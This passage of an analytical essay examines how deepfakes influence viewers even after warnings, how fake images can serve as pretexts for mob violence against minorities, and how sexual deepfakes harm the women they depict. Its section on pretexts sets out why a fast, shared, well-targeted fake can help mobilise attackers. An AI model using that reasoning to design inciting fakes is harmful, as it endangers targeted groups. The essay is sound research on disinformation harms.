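The third experiment had 223 British participants and used a different story, in which a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessed that someone had seen her eating a burger. When asked whether this had happened, viewers of the deepfake who got the specific warning gave an average rating of 1.04, while viewers of a real version with no warning averaged 2.00. The 30 warned viewers who thought the video was a deepfake averaged 0.67, and half of them still believed the story because of what she said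 in the video.

This experiment is weaker evidence of continued influence because it had no control group. The researchers could only compare warned viewers with the midpoint of the scale, because they didn't measure what people thought of Palmer without hearing her confess. If that baseline was close to Carter's, the fake still moved warned viewers by about 1.4 points. But people may suspect any vegan influencer who faces such a question of having eaten the burger. In that case, the baseline could be well above zero, and the fake might have added very little.

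Carter and Palmer are fictional, which makes all three experiments hard to interpret. Clark and Lewandowsky point out that film viewers rarely think a character is innocent of his on-screen crimes just because the film is fiction. Their participants may have treated the confession as part of the story too. The researchers can't rule this out, though they note that none of the written explanations showed confusion about the fictional set-up. This is only weak evidence, since people who took the video as part of a story would have no reason to say so. Participants also knew almost nothing else about Carter, whereas voters can compare a video of a real official with his record.

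Even taken at face value, these results are mostly about belief. The participants did not believe the video showed a real confession, but they still concluded that Carter had taken a bribe. This again counts only against the strict version of the deception view. The warned viewers in the first experiment also rated Carter 1.3 points less suitable for public office than the controls did, as one would expect if they thought he was corrupt.

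### A fake witness

Spearing and colleagues ran two experiments in which the person in the deepfake accused someone else. Each had 1,250 British participants, who read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a woman in a podcast say she had seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, driving the car. Some of these viewers first read that the video had "been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was therefore likely to be false. A control group saw no video.

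Warned viewers thought Whittaker less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but guiltier than the control group did. The samples were much larger than in the Carter experiments, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. However, the control group had never heard the accusation, which could exaggerate the effect. In the first experiment, half of the guilt score came from written answers. An answer that didn't mention Whittaker counted as −3, and one that mentioned an unconfirmed claim about him counted as 0. A warned viewer who reported the accusation but doubted it would therefore have looked more influenced than someone who had never heard it.

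The second experiment used only ratings and still found the effect, so the scoring can't be the whole explanation. A better control group would have read that someone had circulated a fake video accusing Whittaker. Comparing that group with the warned viewers would show what watching the video adds to knowing about it.

Spearing and colleagues also tried to make the witness less believable. In the first experiment, she spoke with either a British or an Indian accent, and they expected British participants to trust the Indian accent less. Instead, participants who heard the Indian accent found the witness more reliable and Whittaker guiltier. They suggest that people notice flaws in artificial speech more easily when the accent is their own.

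In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Discrediting her made people think Whittaker less guilty, but the warning made more difference when she was introduced as a doctor. Together, the warning and the attack on her character removed only about half of the effect that the doctor's accusation had on unwarned viewers.

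The published statistics also imply that the witness's character mattered to people who had seen the warning. This is odd, because if the video is fake, the witness never made the accusation and her fraud convictions are irrelevant. Warned viewers may have been unsure that the video was fake, in which case it would have been reasonable to care about her honesty. Or they may have judged her as they would someone in a story, a difficulty the Carter videos also raise.

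The researchers were somewhat surprised that the effect persisted, since corrections often eliminate the influence of false accusations on people's impressions of someone. They think the gap explanation may account for the difference. Earlier studies mostly used several loosely described acts, whereas the hit-and-run was a specific event with no other suspect. A good test would be to tell some participants that the police had found another driver. If Whittaker's guilt ratings then fell to the control group's level, that would support the gap explanation.

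### Disbelief and damage to real politicians

Michael Hameleers and three colleagues avoided some of the problems of fictional politicians by using real ones in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake that clashed with the politician's known views. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi appeared to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the US Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme speech against immigration.

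The researchers questioned participants three times over a week in 2021. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that people in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought less of the two politicians after watching them. Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politicians, while those who already disliked them had little room to think worse. Americans who saw the Pelosi video did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

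This is better evidence of influence without belief than the Carter experiments, because it measures people's feelings about the politicians rather than whether they accepted an accusation. But low believability ratings again show only that people were suspicious of the video, and averages can hide a minority who believed it.

Let *m* be the proportion of viewers who believed the deepfake, *B* the average fall in support among them, and *K* the average fall among everyone else. The overall fall is

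*m* × *B* + (1 − *m*) × *K*

If 10% of viewers believed the video and lowered their rating by two points, and nobody else changed their mind, average support would fall by 0.2 points. Researchers could then accurately report that most viewers doubted the video and that support fell slightly, even though the whole drop came from viewers who believed it.

*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an earlier experiment, compared plausible and implausible deepfakes of a prominent Democrat among 1,187 people in the same two countries. The implausible ones were less credible but did more damage to the politician. This could happen even if the fakes affected only people who believed them, because an outrageous statement does more damage to someone's reputation among those who believe it. Suppose 40% of viewers believe a plausible fake and lower their rating of the politician by half a point,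 while 15% believe an outrageous one and lower theirs by two points. The average falls across all viewers are then 0.2 and 0.3 points.

The fact-check results in the 2026 research are harder to explain by a hidden minority of believers. Some participants read a fact-check straight after watching the deepfake. They found the video even less believable than other viewers did, but their opinions of the politicians did not recover. If only believers had lowered their opinions, convincing some of them that the video was fake should have undone part of the damage. But the recovery might have been too small to detect if there were few believers and the fact-check persuaded only some of them.

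The wording of the fact-checks may matter too. Petrova describes them as point-by-point refutations of the statements in the videos. A viewer could learn that a claim about the Capitol riot is wrong and still believe that Pelosi made it, in which case the refutation would make her look worse. The fact-checks tested by Dan may have repaired more of the damage because viewers knew nothing else against the fictitious politician.

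Watching the deepfake twice did further damage to Pelosi's reputation but didn't make the video more believable. This is hard to explain by belief alone, but an association or emotion that grows with exposure could explain it. It seems more likely than not that some viewers thought less of the politicians without believing the videos, though the experiments do not show how much of the damage happened this way. Researchers could help by reporting how far support fell among viewers who were certain that the video was fake, although those viewers may have had different politics from the others to begin with.

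### How long the influence lasts

The damage to Pelosi and Buma had largely disappeared by the end of the week, which looks more like a passing emotion than a lasting association. It also counts against the idea that people quickly forget that a scene was fake, since the influence should then have grown, a pattern psychologists call a sleeper effect. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) explains that people at first remember both a message and the reason to dismiss it, but the link between the two weakens over time until only the message comes to mind.

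A week may be too short for that to happen. People can remember the source of a video quite well, at least at first. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* describes an experiment in which participants watched labelled videos of Joe Biden, some real and some fake, and then said whether each statement had come from a real video or a deepfake. They were right about 93.8% of the statements from deepfakes and 84.2% of those from real videos. They tended to call videos deepfakes when unsure, so the first figure probably overstates how well they remembered.

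Other research provides little evidence about how long the effects last. Ching and colleagues searched for experiments and surveys on how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour, and found only 22 papers published by April 2024. None followed participants over a longer period. The findings were mixed, many of the methods were poor, and most studies did not compare deepfakes with other kinds of misinformation. Few papers tested what happens after a specific warning, so they provide only indirect evidence about people who know a video is fake.

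The review does support the narrower claim that deepfakes can worsen attitudes to a politician even when viewers don't rate them as credible. Weikmann and colleagues found that distrusted clips affected beliefs about von der Leyen in the same way. The review also supports the claim that deepfakes can give people false memories of events, but in the two relevant papers they did so no more than plain text. People may therefore be no more likely to remember a vivid scene than a written story after they forget where it came from.

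The evidence on emotion is also unsettled. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found that labels can affect how people process a face as soon as they see it, and distinguished this from an effect on emotion. If a label changes people's judgement of a picture but not how it makes them feel, the feeling could still influence them. But the paper also cites an earlier study in which brain activity in a later stage of processing changed when participants believed a smiling face was fake.

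### Influence below the level of belief

Harris describes automatic associations, such as the fear that keeps some visitors off the Grand Canyon Skywalk. These give a philosophical reason to expect that a fake will still have some influence on people who fully accept a correction. Much of his case rests on research into implicit bias. People who sincerely reject racism may still associate a racial group with danger, and the association may affect whom they hire. Such associations respond to what people see around them, and even brief exposure to posters linking immigrants to crime can strengthen them.

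A propagandist can use a fake to influence people without changing their beliefs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, videos circulated that claimed to show vaccinated people shaking uncontrollably or struggling to walk. Harris sees no reason to think that these videos were more convincing than written claims, but he expects that they made some viewers hesitate to get vaccinated even though those viewers saw no good reason to hesitate. He also gives the example of voters who associate a candidate with an accusation they reject. This resembles what Russians call the "rotten herring" technique, which makes the public associate a person with a scandalous allegation.

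He therefore defines disinformation as content meant to manipulate behaviour by producing beliefs or belief-like states that people ought not to have, or by preventing those they ought to have. The content need not be false. A politician who constantly repeats accurate figures on crimes by immigrants could be spreading disinformation if the aim is to make people associate immigrants with crime.

This definition is very broad, and Harris admits that he can't fully supply the standard it needs for deciding when an association is mistaken. A belief is mistaken if it is false, but associating immigrants with crime might correspond to the false claim that all immigrants are criminals or to the true claim that some are. He relies on the intuition that certain associations are plainly bad. He defends the definition's breadth by arguing that propagandists want to change behaviour and rarely care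 whether they do it through beliefs or associations.

Chouraqui (2026) argues in *What Post‐Truth Politics Does to the Belief‐Desire Model* that "post-truth politics", if the phrase means anything, describes political speech that wins support without the public believing it to be either true or false.

A critic could object that these associations are really beliefs held with little confidence. Rail staff in Lancaster could reasonably stop trains because of a picture they doubted, and someone who thinks the glass platform has a one in a million chance of breaking might reasonably stay off it. But this doesn't explain the platform very well, because most of the visitors who refuse to step on it probably drove to the canyon and would accept that the drive was more dangerous.

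The objection is stronger for political fakes. A voter who thinks there is a 2% chance that a serious accusation is true has some reason to prefer another candidate, especially if the two are otherwise similar. The accused candidate's loss of support would then come from that small degree of belief, and conclusive proof that the accusation was fabricated would reverse it. If Harris is right, some of the loss would remain even after such proof.

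To test whether a deepfake influences people who know it is fake, researchers need viewers who are certain it is fake, and a warning seldom makes them certain. Researchers could have participants make the deepfake themselves by typing the words a politician will appear to say. If those participants liked the politician less after watching it, the reason could not be that they still suspected the video was real.

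## How a fake serves as a pretext

People who use a fake as a pretext already want to do something, and the fake gives them a reason they can offer in public. The method is much older than AI. *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism* (Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui, 2024) quotes a former chief justice of Pakistan, who said in 2015 that most of the country's blasphemy cases rested on false accusations, which came from property disputes and personal or family vendettas and led to mob violence. Someone who wants a neighbour's land can't expect a crowd to help take it, but may get one by accusing the neighbour of burning a Quran.

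A fake picture could serve the same purpose. Suppose that some residents of a town want to drive asylum seekers out of a local hotel:

1. They want this before any fake appears.
2. They hold back, because even many of their friends would condemn an unprovoked attack.
3. Someone posts a fake picture of men from the hotel beating a nurse, which gives the residents a reason that others may accept.
4. The picture spreads, and the replies show the residents who else is angry and who might join them.
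5. Some of them attack the hotel, and afterwards they say that they did it for the nurse.

A fake is a pretext only if people already wanted to act before they saw it. If the residents had no quarrel with the hotel until they saw the picture, this would be an ordinary case of deception. A real crowd would probably include both kinds of people, along with some whose dislike of the hotel gave them a motive but who would never have attacked it without believing that a nurse had been hurt.

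All of these people would give the same explanation afterwards, so their explanations are poor evidence of why they acted. Messages they sent each other before the picture appeared would be much better evidence.

### The demand for reasons

People may need a reason to satisfy themselves as well as others. In *The marketplace of rationalizations* (2022), the philosopher Daniel Williams explains that people cannot believe something just because it would be useful. No amount of money, for example, could make you sincerely think that the moon is made of cheese. People who want to believe something out of loyalty or self-interest must first find what looks like evidence for it. When many people want the same belief, others can earn money, attention or status by supplying that evidence. Williams calls such evidence a rationalisation and compares the suppliers to defence lawyers, who argue for a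 conclusion that someone else has already chosen.

People want rationalisations more when something threatens a belief they want to keep. Fresh evidence of a country's wrongdoing, for example, makes its nationalists keener to hear excuses. Image generators now let anyone supply one kind of rationalisation, a suitable picture, within minutes of bad news.

Williams calls his article speculative, but he cites some evidence for it. The political slant of American newspapers follows their readers' politics much more closely than their owners'. In another study, partisans who accepted a fact-checker's correction of a claim that favoured their party did not support the party any less. Williams takes this as a sign that they had used the claim to justify support they already felt. His interpretation is reasonable, but most people have many reasons for supporting a party, so losing one should make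 little difference even if they had sincerely relied on it.

Warzel and Caulfield (2025), in *The Internet Is Worse Than a Brainwashing Machine*, apply a similar idea to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They argue that misinformation is powerful because it helps people keep their beliefs as contrary evidence mounts, and that it rarely changes minds. The Week's *'Conspiracy theorizing is a deeply ingrained human phenomenon'* quotes their description of the internet as a "justification machine", which offered excuses for the attack while the mob was still storming the building. But the supply of excuses can't be the full explanation, because Democrats use the same internet, as the title of a hostile blog post hints (*The Internet Inevitably Leads to Information Brain Rot! (Unless You're a Democrat)*, 2025).

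An excuse that appears after an attack can't have caused it, but it may make the next attack more likely if people learn that someone will always provide a defence.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier goes further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that false rumours about an enemy's crimes mostly follow hostility and do little to create it, because people who already want to attack a group look for stories to justify an attack. Williams quotes his remark that people need to evaluate a justification "only superficially". Someone who has already decided to attack a neighbour loses little if the stated reason turns out to be wrong, provided that other people accept it for long enough.

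*Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?* (2022) makes the related argument that people can believe rumours and conspiracy theories "reflectively", which means that they agree with them but the belief has little effect on what else they think or do. In 2016, for example, a false story spread that prominent Democrats were abusing children at a pizzeria in Washington. One man went there with a rifle to rescue the children. Almost everyone else who said they believed the story did not act as people would if they learned that children were being held captive nearby.

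The chapter also notes that different cultures use different false beliefs to justify similar behaviour, which suggests that the beliefs matter less than the behaviour. But the variation shows only that no particular false belief is necessary. If people in every culture need some false belief before they will attack a minority, false beliefs may still matter a great deal.

Rumours can also create hostility. In *Beyond Hate Speech*, Mjelva, Schutte and colleagues (2025) conclude from a preregistered survey experiment with 3,075 participants that online rumours can easily raise tension between groups in divided societies. Resentment in a survey may not lead to violence, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that rumours only follow hostility. Hostility could lead a group to spread a rumour, which could then make the group more hostile.

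### Rumours before riots

The political scientist Donald Horowitz studied about 150 deadly ethnic riots in some 50 countries, along with about 50 cases in which a riot might have occurred but did not. He uses the term for sudden attacks in which civilians from one ethnic group kill civilians from another, choosing victims because of their group. USIP's *Lethal Ethnic Riots* (2003), a report from the United States Institute of Peace on a talk he gave there, lists four conditions that together best explain such riots:

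- hostility between the groups
- an event that provokes intense anger
- a strong sense that killing is justified
- a belief among the rioters that they face little risk

Rumours mainly help attackers feel justified. Horowitz, in *Group Loyalty and Ethnic Violence*, says they are very often the last thing to happen before the killing starts. The usual stories are that the other group has poisoned the water supply, mutilated women or raised an army. In Sri Lanka, people heard that a Tamil army was marching south, and in northern Nigeria that an Igbo army was marching north, but neither army existed. Such rumours, many of which describe exactly what the crowd itself is about to do, let attackers think of themselves as defenders.

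Horowitz's account of rumours in riots fits the steps of a pretext quite well. He writes that "there is already a demand for violence", and thinks it more important to ask why ordinary people accept a rumour than who started it. But he also finds that the rioters are convinced they are doing the right thing. They are hostile before the rumour arrives, and they seem to believe it when it does. His work therefore supports the view that rumours serve existing hostility, but gives little support to the view that they can do so without anyone believing them.

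Rumours of aggression precede nearly all deadly ethnic riots, but this does not by itself show that rumours cause riots, because they may also be common in tense places where no riot follows. If tense places produced a hundred rumours for every riot, a rumour would be a poor warning sign even though almost every riot had one. Researchers can therefore learn from cases in which a riot nearly happened, by checking whether rumours were rarer or less believed there.

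Petersen, Osmundsen and Tooby (2020), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and the Functions of Falsehood*, use Horowitz's work to argue that false stories help groups coordinate. Few people want to attack alone, so a group that wants to fight must get its members to pay attention to the same thing at the same time, which a shocking story about the enemy does. In their account, people pass the story on mainly to signal that they are ready to fight, and those who receive it want to know how many others are ready too, so the story doesn't have to be true to serve either purpose.

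They describe two other uses for falsehoods. Repeating a wild accusation that outsiders condemn shows loyalty to a group, because the speaker gives up the outsiders' good opinion, whereas anyone can agree with an obvious truth. A leader can also appear dominant by contradicting well-known facts, which shows a willingness to defy those who object.

Petersen and colleagues present these ideas as hypotheses and say they are not offering firm evidence for them. Their claim that these tendencies evolved through ancestral conflict is the hardest to test, but the argument about coordination doesn't depend on it, because people could learn from experience that a shocking story brings out a crowd.

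Coordination is difficult to separate from belief. Horowitz observed, for example, that more gruesome rumours tend to come before more brutal massacres. Petersen and colleagues suggest that members of the crowd learn from the rumour how much violence the others have in mind. But people who sincerely believe in a worse crime may also want a harsher revenge, and a group with deeper hatred may both invent worse stories and kill more people.

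Their account predicts that people who want to mobilise a group will prefer stories that nobody can check, such as crimes committed in secret or far away, because a correction could distract the group or embarrass those who shared the story. An AI image of a named place is often easy to check. A fact-checker can phone the hospital it shows or find a watermark, but nobody can disprove a vague story about a poisoned well within a day. If Petersen and colleagues are right, an AI image should work best as a pretext when events move faster than corrections, or when the image shows somewhere that outsiders can't reach.

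### The arrest photograph

On 22 January 2026, the US homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and protester in Minnesota. The White House then posted a version altered to show Levy Armstrong crying. The Associated Press article *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026) reports that the deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, answered critics that the "memes will continue", and that another press official mocked the criticism.

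The picture was not a pretext for the arrest, because the arrest had already happened and the tears would not have been a reason for it. The picture may have helped some viewers justify an attitude, such as contempt for protesters, but this is an inference, and the same viewers could have felt just as much contempt on seeing the real photograph.

The word "meme" fits the definition of a pretext better. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that calling the picture a meme seemed to be an attempt to present it as a joke, presumably to protect the White House from criticism for posting manipulated media. He found the picture's purpose "much more ambiguous" than that of the administration's earlier cartoons. If Rand is right, the officials' stated reason for posting the picture was not their real one, though he is also guessing at their motives.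 Dorr's reply could equally have been the kind of defiance that Petersen and colleagues describe, in which a leader gains by refusing to apologise.

The excuse works only if enough people accept that the picture was a joke. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, said people who spend a lot of time online would instantly recognise it as a meme, while their grandparents might not understand it and would ask about it because it looked real. The same picture can therefore deceive some people while others defend it as humour.

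### Pets in Springfield

The false claim that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets began as a rumour, with no picture. JD Vance repeated it in September 2024. The city manager, Bryan Heck, later said that he had told a member of Vance's staff on 9 September that the claims were baseless. Donald Trump repeated the claim in a televised debate on 10 September. On 15 September, Vance told CNN that he was willing to "create stories so that the American media actually pays attention" to people's suffering. He then said that he meant creating media interest, and that the accounts had come from his constituents.

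Vance's words are unusually good evidence that his purpose did not depend on whether the story was true. He wanted coverage of immigration, and the story about pets drew it. But his words do not prove that he thought the story was false. He may have trusted his constituents more than a city official, or thought the story was uncertain but worth repeating.

Bomb threats then closed schools and public buildings in Springfield. Governor Mike DeWine said on 16 September that there had been at least 33, that all were hoaxes, and that some came from abroad. The timing makes it very likely that the publicity led to the threats, but the callers' motives are much less clear. Some may have believed the story, some may have already hated Haitians, and others may have wanted to cause trouble in whichever town was in the news.

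The openly artificial pictures of Trump cuddling cats and ducks let people support the accusation without stating it. Someone who posts a picture of Trump rescuing a duck hasn't claimed that the duck was in danger, so they have nothing to retract when the accusation turns out to be false. The pictures may also have made the story more fun to spread and shown supporters how many others were joining in. These effects are plausible, but the accusation was already famous when the pictures flooded X, so the pictures probably added only a little to the harm.

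### The Birmingham hospital

In 2025, a fake picture circulated that supposedly showed a "migrant mob" in a hospital in Birmingham, England. Its subject suggests that it could have served as a pretext, though this is not documented. People who already blamed immigration for pressure on the health service could have cited the picture whether or not they thought it was real. Better evidence would be a message in which someone used it to recruit people for a protest, or a protester who pointed to it afterwards.

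A caption such as "this is why we need to close the border" would show that someone had used the picture to justify an attitude, but not that the picture had changed anything, since the person may have wanted to close the border for years.

In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) list social unrest and vigilante violence among the harms that AI fakes could contribute to. They rated 24 of the 112 items in their sample as having little potential for harm because too few people believed them. This criterion makes sense for harm through belief, but it could underrate a fake that people cite without believing it.

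### If any pretext would do

Critics of the focus on fakes can argue that a pretext is almost by definition replaceable. If the residents of the imaginary town already want to attack the hotel, they could cite a real crime, an old rumour or a rise in local rents. Removing the picture of the nurse would then achieve very little. Williams strengthens this objection by noting that partisan media rely much more on selected truths than on falsehoods, and any large group will provide a few true stories of bad behaviour.

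Whether the objection succeeds depends on how good the alternatives are. Let *f* be the probability of an attack if the fake appears. Let *r* be the probability that another usable pretext would turn up in time without it, and *g* the probability of an attack if one did. Assuming that nobody attacks without a pretext, the fake increases the probability of an attack by

*f* − *r* × *g*

Suppose *f* is 0.3. If another pretext is almost sure to appear (*r* = 0.9) and would work just as well (*g* = 0.3), the fake adds only 0.03. If another pretext has an even chance of appearing (*r* = 0.5) and would work less well (*g* = 0.2), the fake adds 0.2, two thirds of the total risk. These numbers are invented, but they show that a fake may greatly increase the harm done even by people who are only looking for an excuse.

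A substitute pretext might work less well than a fake, partly because a fake can appear within minutes. A pretext that comes a day late may be useless, because anger fades, crowds go home and police arrive. According to the USIP report, rioters choose moments when their targets are unprotected.

Horowitz writes, contrary to the common view, that "not just any precipitating event will do" to set off a riot, even in a tense place. He argues that the event must seem both to threaten the attackers' group and to justify violence against the other. Private quarrels and personal insults seldom lead to riots. Someone who wants a pretext can use an image generator to make one that meets both conditions, instead of waiting for a real event that does. The fake can show the right victim, the right attacker and a place that everyone in town recognises.

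The third advantage is that everyone can see the same picture. Suppose that 1,000 people are angry enough to attack the hotel, but each will go only if they expect at least 100 others. If twenty different rumours reach 50 people each, nobody has reason to expect that many others, and nobody goes. If one picture reaches all 1,000, and 300 of them publicly reply that they are going, everyone has reason to expect enough company. Any of the twenty rumours might also have worked if it had reached all of them.

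Social media posts are a fairly weak signal of this kind. Reposting takes a second, and many reposts come from automated accounts or people hundreds of miles away. Three hundred reposts might bring three people to the hotel. Posts in a local messaging group where members recognise each other's names would be a much stronger signal.

AI also makes substitutes easier to find. If a platform removes the picture of the nurse, someone can generate a picture of an injured child a few minutes later. The ability to make fakes could therefore add a lot of harm even when each fake adds little. Someone deciding whether to remove one picture needs to know how much harm that picture adds, but someone setting limits on an image generator needs to know how much harm all such pictures add together.

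Substituting one rumour for another can also change who gets hurt. A campaign that wanted to talk about immigration could probably have used a rumour about another city just as well, but the difference mattered to the children in Springfield whose schools closed. Hardly anyone outside Ohio was thinking about Springfield before the rumour, so it is hard to believe that the city would have received dozens of bomb threats that week without it. Another town might have received the threats instead, in which case the rumour moved the harm without increasing it much.

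Several kinds of evidence would help to measure what a fake added in a particular case:

- **Plans made earlier.** If organisers had already chosen a date and a target before the fake appeared, it probably added little.
- **What happened after exposure.** If organisers switched to another story and just as many people turned up, the fake was replaceable.
- **Places the fake did not reach.** Researchers could compare similar towns where it spread and where an accident, such as a platform outage, kept it out.
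- **The choice of target.** If people attacked the building in the picture rather than a more obvious one, the fake at least influenced where they went.

A comparison between towns would be the most convincing of these, because it would show what happened where the fake didn't spread. Such comparisons would be rare, because riots are uncommon and popular fakes reach most places at once.

### Who has to believe it

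A person can use a pretext without believing it, but other people may have to believe it for it to work. Badrinathan and colleagues tested this in late 2022 with 1,800 Hindus in Uttar Pradesh, India, and 1,500 people in Punjab, Pakistan. Each participant listened through headphones to three news reports, modelled on real incidents, about mobs that attacked someone because of a rumour. In one Indian report, the rumour was that a Muslim man had kidnapped a Hindu woman to convert her. In randomly chosen reports, the newsreader added that journalists had investigated for a month and found the rumour baseless.

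The correction reduced participants' support for the mob, rated on a ten-point scale, and the support they attributed to their neighbours, by 8–10% in India and 17–19% in Pakistan. It also made participants keener to see the mob punished. Many people evidently approve of violence partly because they think the victim did something wrong. The participants were bystanders, and Horowitz thinks bystanders' approval allows rioters to kill and then return to ordinary life.

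The correction worked about as well on people who distrusted the minority as on people who did not. This counts against the idea that hostile people use rumours only as excuses, because if they did, the correction should have worked less well on them.

One Indian rumour, about a man accused of transporting cow meat, was an exception. Correcting it reduced belief but not support for the mob. We would expect this if people wanted to approve of the attack and the accusation was only a pretext. Cow protection is a prominent political cause in Uttar Pradesh, so participants may have been supporting the cause rather than judging the case. But the result comes from a single story, and people may also have felt that the mob had acted in good faith on what it knew at the time.

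Badrinathan and colleagues say that their design cannot show whether rumours lead people to support violence or merely serve as a pretext for it. They measured opinions about past attacks immediately after an unusually thorough correction, and did not ask whether anyone would join a mob.

How much belief a pretext needs depends on the audience. A court hearing a self-defence claim has to decide whether the threat was real, or at least whether the defendant reasonably thought it was, so a fake is useful there only while the judge or jury might accept it. The blasphemy accuser in Pakistan likewise needs a crowd that believes the charge. In both cases someone cynically exploits other people's belief, so deception still causes the harm.

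Voters are a less demanding audience. They may accept a weak reason because they like the politician, just as people excuse falsehoods that help their side. Yet the suppliers of pretexts act as if belief matters. Williams argues that information is useless as a rationalisation once its consumers know it is false, and he points out that partisan broadcasters work hard to discredit fact-checkers, scientists and rival media. They would have little reason to do this if their audience didn't care whether the stories were true. But he accepts a reviewer's point that some people want justifications for beliefs they only pretend to hold, and that these people are likely to be especially careless about the quality of those justifications.

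A pretext requires the least belief from allies. Each resident of the imaginary town might doubt the picture of the nurse but assume that the others believe it. In that case nobody believes that the event happened, so the strict version of the deception view fails. The looser version still holds, because each resident is wrong about what the others believe and might stay at home if they learned that the others had doubts too.

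A pretext could even work without any false belief. The residents might all know that the picture is fake, know that the others know, and treat its appearance as the agreed sign to meet at the hotel. Their belief that the others are ready to attack would then be true. This would contradict the looser version too, but none of the cases or experiments here clearly shows it happening. Horowitz's rioters seem to have believed their rumours, and the bystanders surveyed in India and Pakistan mostly cared whether the rumours were true.

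A fake that nobody believes would be the easiest to replace. If the residents need only a signal, a group chat message with a date and place would be enough, and the picture adds little except attention. A picture that has to persuade a jury, or reassure neighbours who would otherwise call the police, is much harder to replace because it has to be believed. A pretext can work without belief, but the pretexts that add the most harm probably depend on someone believing them.

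## Harm to the person depicted

The main kind of depiction harm is the harm that a fake sexual picture does to the woman it shows. The picture can hurt her even if every viewer knows it is fake and nobody is looking for a pretext. By contrast, a pretext that nobody believes is easy to replace with another.

In September 2026, during a by-election campaign in the southern Italian region of Calabria, the politician Roberto Vannacci posted a picture of three people about to eat a cake with "Calabria" written on it. One of them was Matilde Siracusano, a member of parliament and junior minister from the rival party Forza Italia. Her partner governs the region. According to il Giornale's *La forzista Matilde Siracusano “spogliata” dall’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), someone had altered a real photograph of her, widening the neckline so much that she seemed to be wearing only underwear beneath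 her jacket.

Siracusano called the picture disgusting and said she was ready to file a legal complaint. She had never been elected in Calabria and had no plans to stand there, so she asked whether Vannacci was attacking her only because of her partner. Vannacci rejected the accusation and pointed to the website that had first published the image, according to Domani's *Vannacci umilia ancora una volta le donne*. Senate president Ignazio La Russa said the picture had injured Siracusano's dignity.

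Probably nobody thought the three had really sat down to eat Calabria. Some viewers may have assumed that Siracusano had posed in that outfit, which would be ordinary deception. But she objected that a would-be national leader had campaigned with software that takes a woman's shirt off, and she would have had the same complaint if every viewer had known she hadn't posed.

Belief played a larger part in the harm from a fake image of Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, in lingerie. CTV News' *Italian PM slams AI generated images of herself* mentions a social media user who seemed to think the picture was real and called her appearance "shameful and unworthy of the institutional role she holds". A label might have changed that user's mind about Meloni, but it would have helped Siracusano much less.

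### Evidence on victims

The targets are overwhelmingly women. The Austrian politician Lena Schilling told a press conference in October 2026 that sexual deepfakes had targeted 50 members of the European Parliament, 46 of them women. Corriere del Ticino's *Una eurodeputata su sei viene «spogliata» online con i deepfake* (2026) reports that this is one in six of the Parliament's women. Since the Parliament has 720 seats, that implies about 276 women and 444 men, so about 1% of the men were targeted. Italian Network's *DONNE E DEEPFAKE* (2026) reports that the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, spoke of 60 members, so the exact count is uncertain.

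Politicians are unusual victims because they have a public platform and many published photographs. Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*. 2.2% said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, and 1.8% admitted to perpetrating it. Careless answers can inflate figures this small, but victims who have never come across the images can't report them.

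The figure may be higher among young people. The child-protection organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and about 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. More than four in five of all respondents thought such images were harmful. They most often cited emotional distress and damage to reputation as reasons, slightly ahead of deception.

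Those answers don't separate the routes cleanly. Damage to a girl's reputation may depend on classmates believing the picture, and some of her distress may come from fearing that they will. Kugler and Pace came closer to separating them in *Deepfake Privacy* (2021) by asking a representative sample of American adults to judge deepfake videos, some of them labeled as fictional. The label made non-pornographic videos seem substantially less wrong but did not do so for pornographic ones.

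This is good evidence that the public sees sexual deepfakes as wrong for reasons other than deception, but only indirect evidence about harm, because participants were judging what someone had done to another person. Better evidence would come from comparing victims whose viewers all knew the images were fake with victims whose viewers were deceived.

The images may also drive women out of public life. Wesolowski and Ali (2026), in *Fact check*, report for the broadcaster DW that sexualised AI content is lowering female politicians' confidence and discouraging women from politics. This is plausible even if nobody is deceived by the images. A student thinking of standing for election could decide against it after seeing what happened to Siracusano. But women in politics also face insults and threats that don't involve AI, so it is hard to say how many would have stayed without the fakes.

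Intimidation can work the same way. Someone who threatens to send a sexual fake to a woman's parents has power over her even if her parents would know it was fake, because she doesn't want them to see it.

### What makes it wrong

Something harms a person if it makes their life worse, whereas someone wrongs a person by treating them in a way they have a right not to be treated. A landlord who secretly reads a tenant's diary wrongs the tenant, even if the tenant's life goes on as before. Philosophers writing about deepfakes have mostly tried to explain the wrong, and they disagree about what it consists of.

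In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), Adrienne de Ruiter argues that the harm to the person depicted lies in losing control over their own likeness. The distinctive wrong, in her view, is using someone's digital face or voice to portray them in a way they would be unwilling to be portrayed. She does not think deepfakes are wrong in themselves, and she judges a particular one by whether the person would object, whether it deceives viewers and why someone made it.

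De Ruiter's account easily explains the Siracusano case, but it is harder to apply to satire. Politicians object to many fair cartoons, and if their objection were enough to make a cartoon wrong, they could veto most of them. De Ruiter can reply that the satirist's purpose also counts. That seems right, but it means that control over one's likeness can't fully explain when a depiction is wrong.
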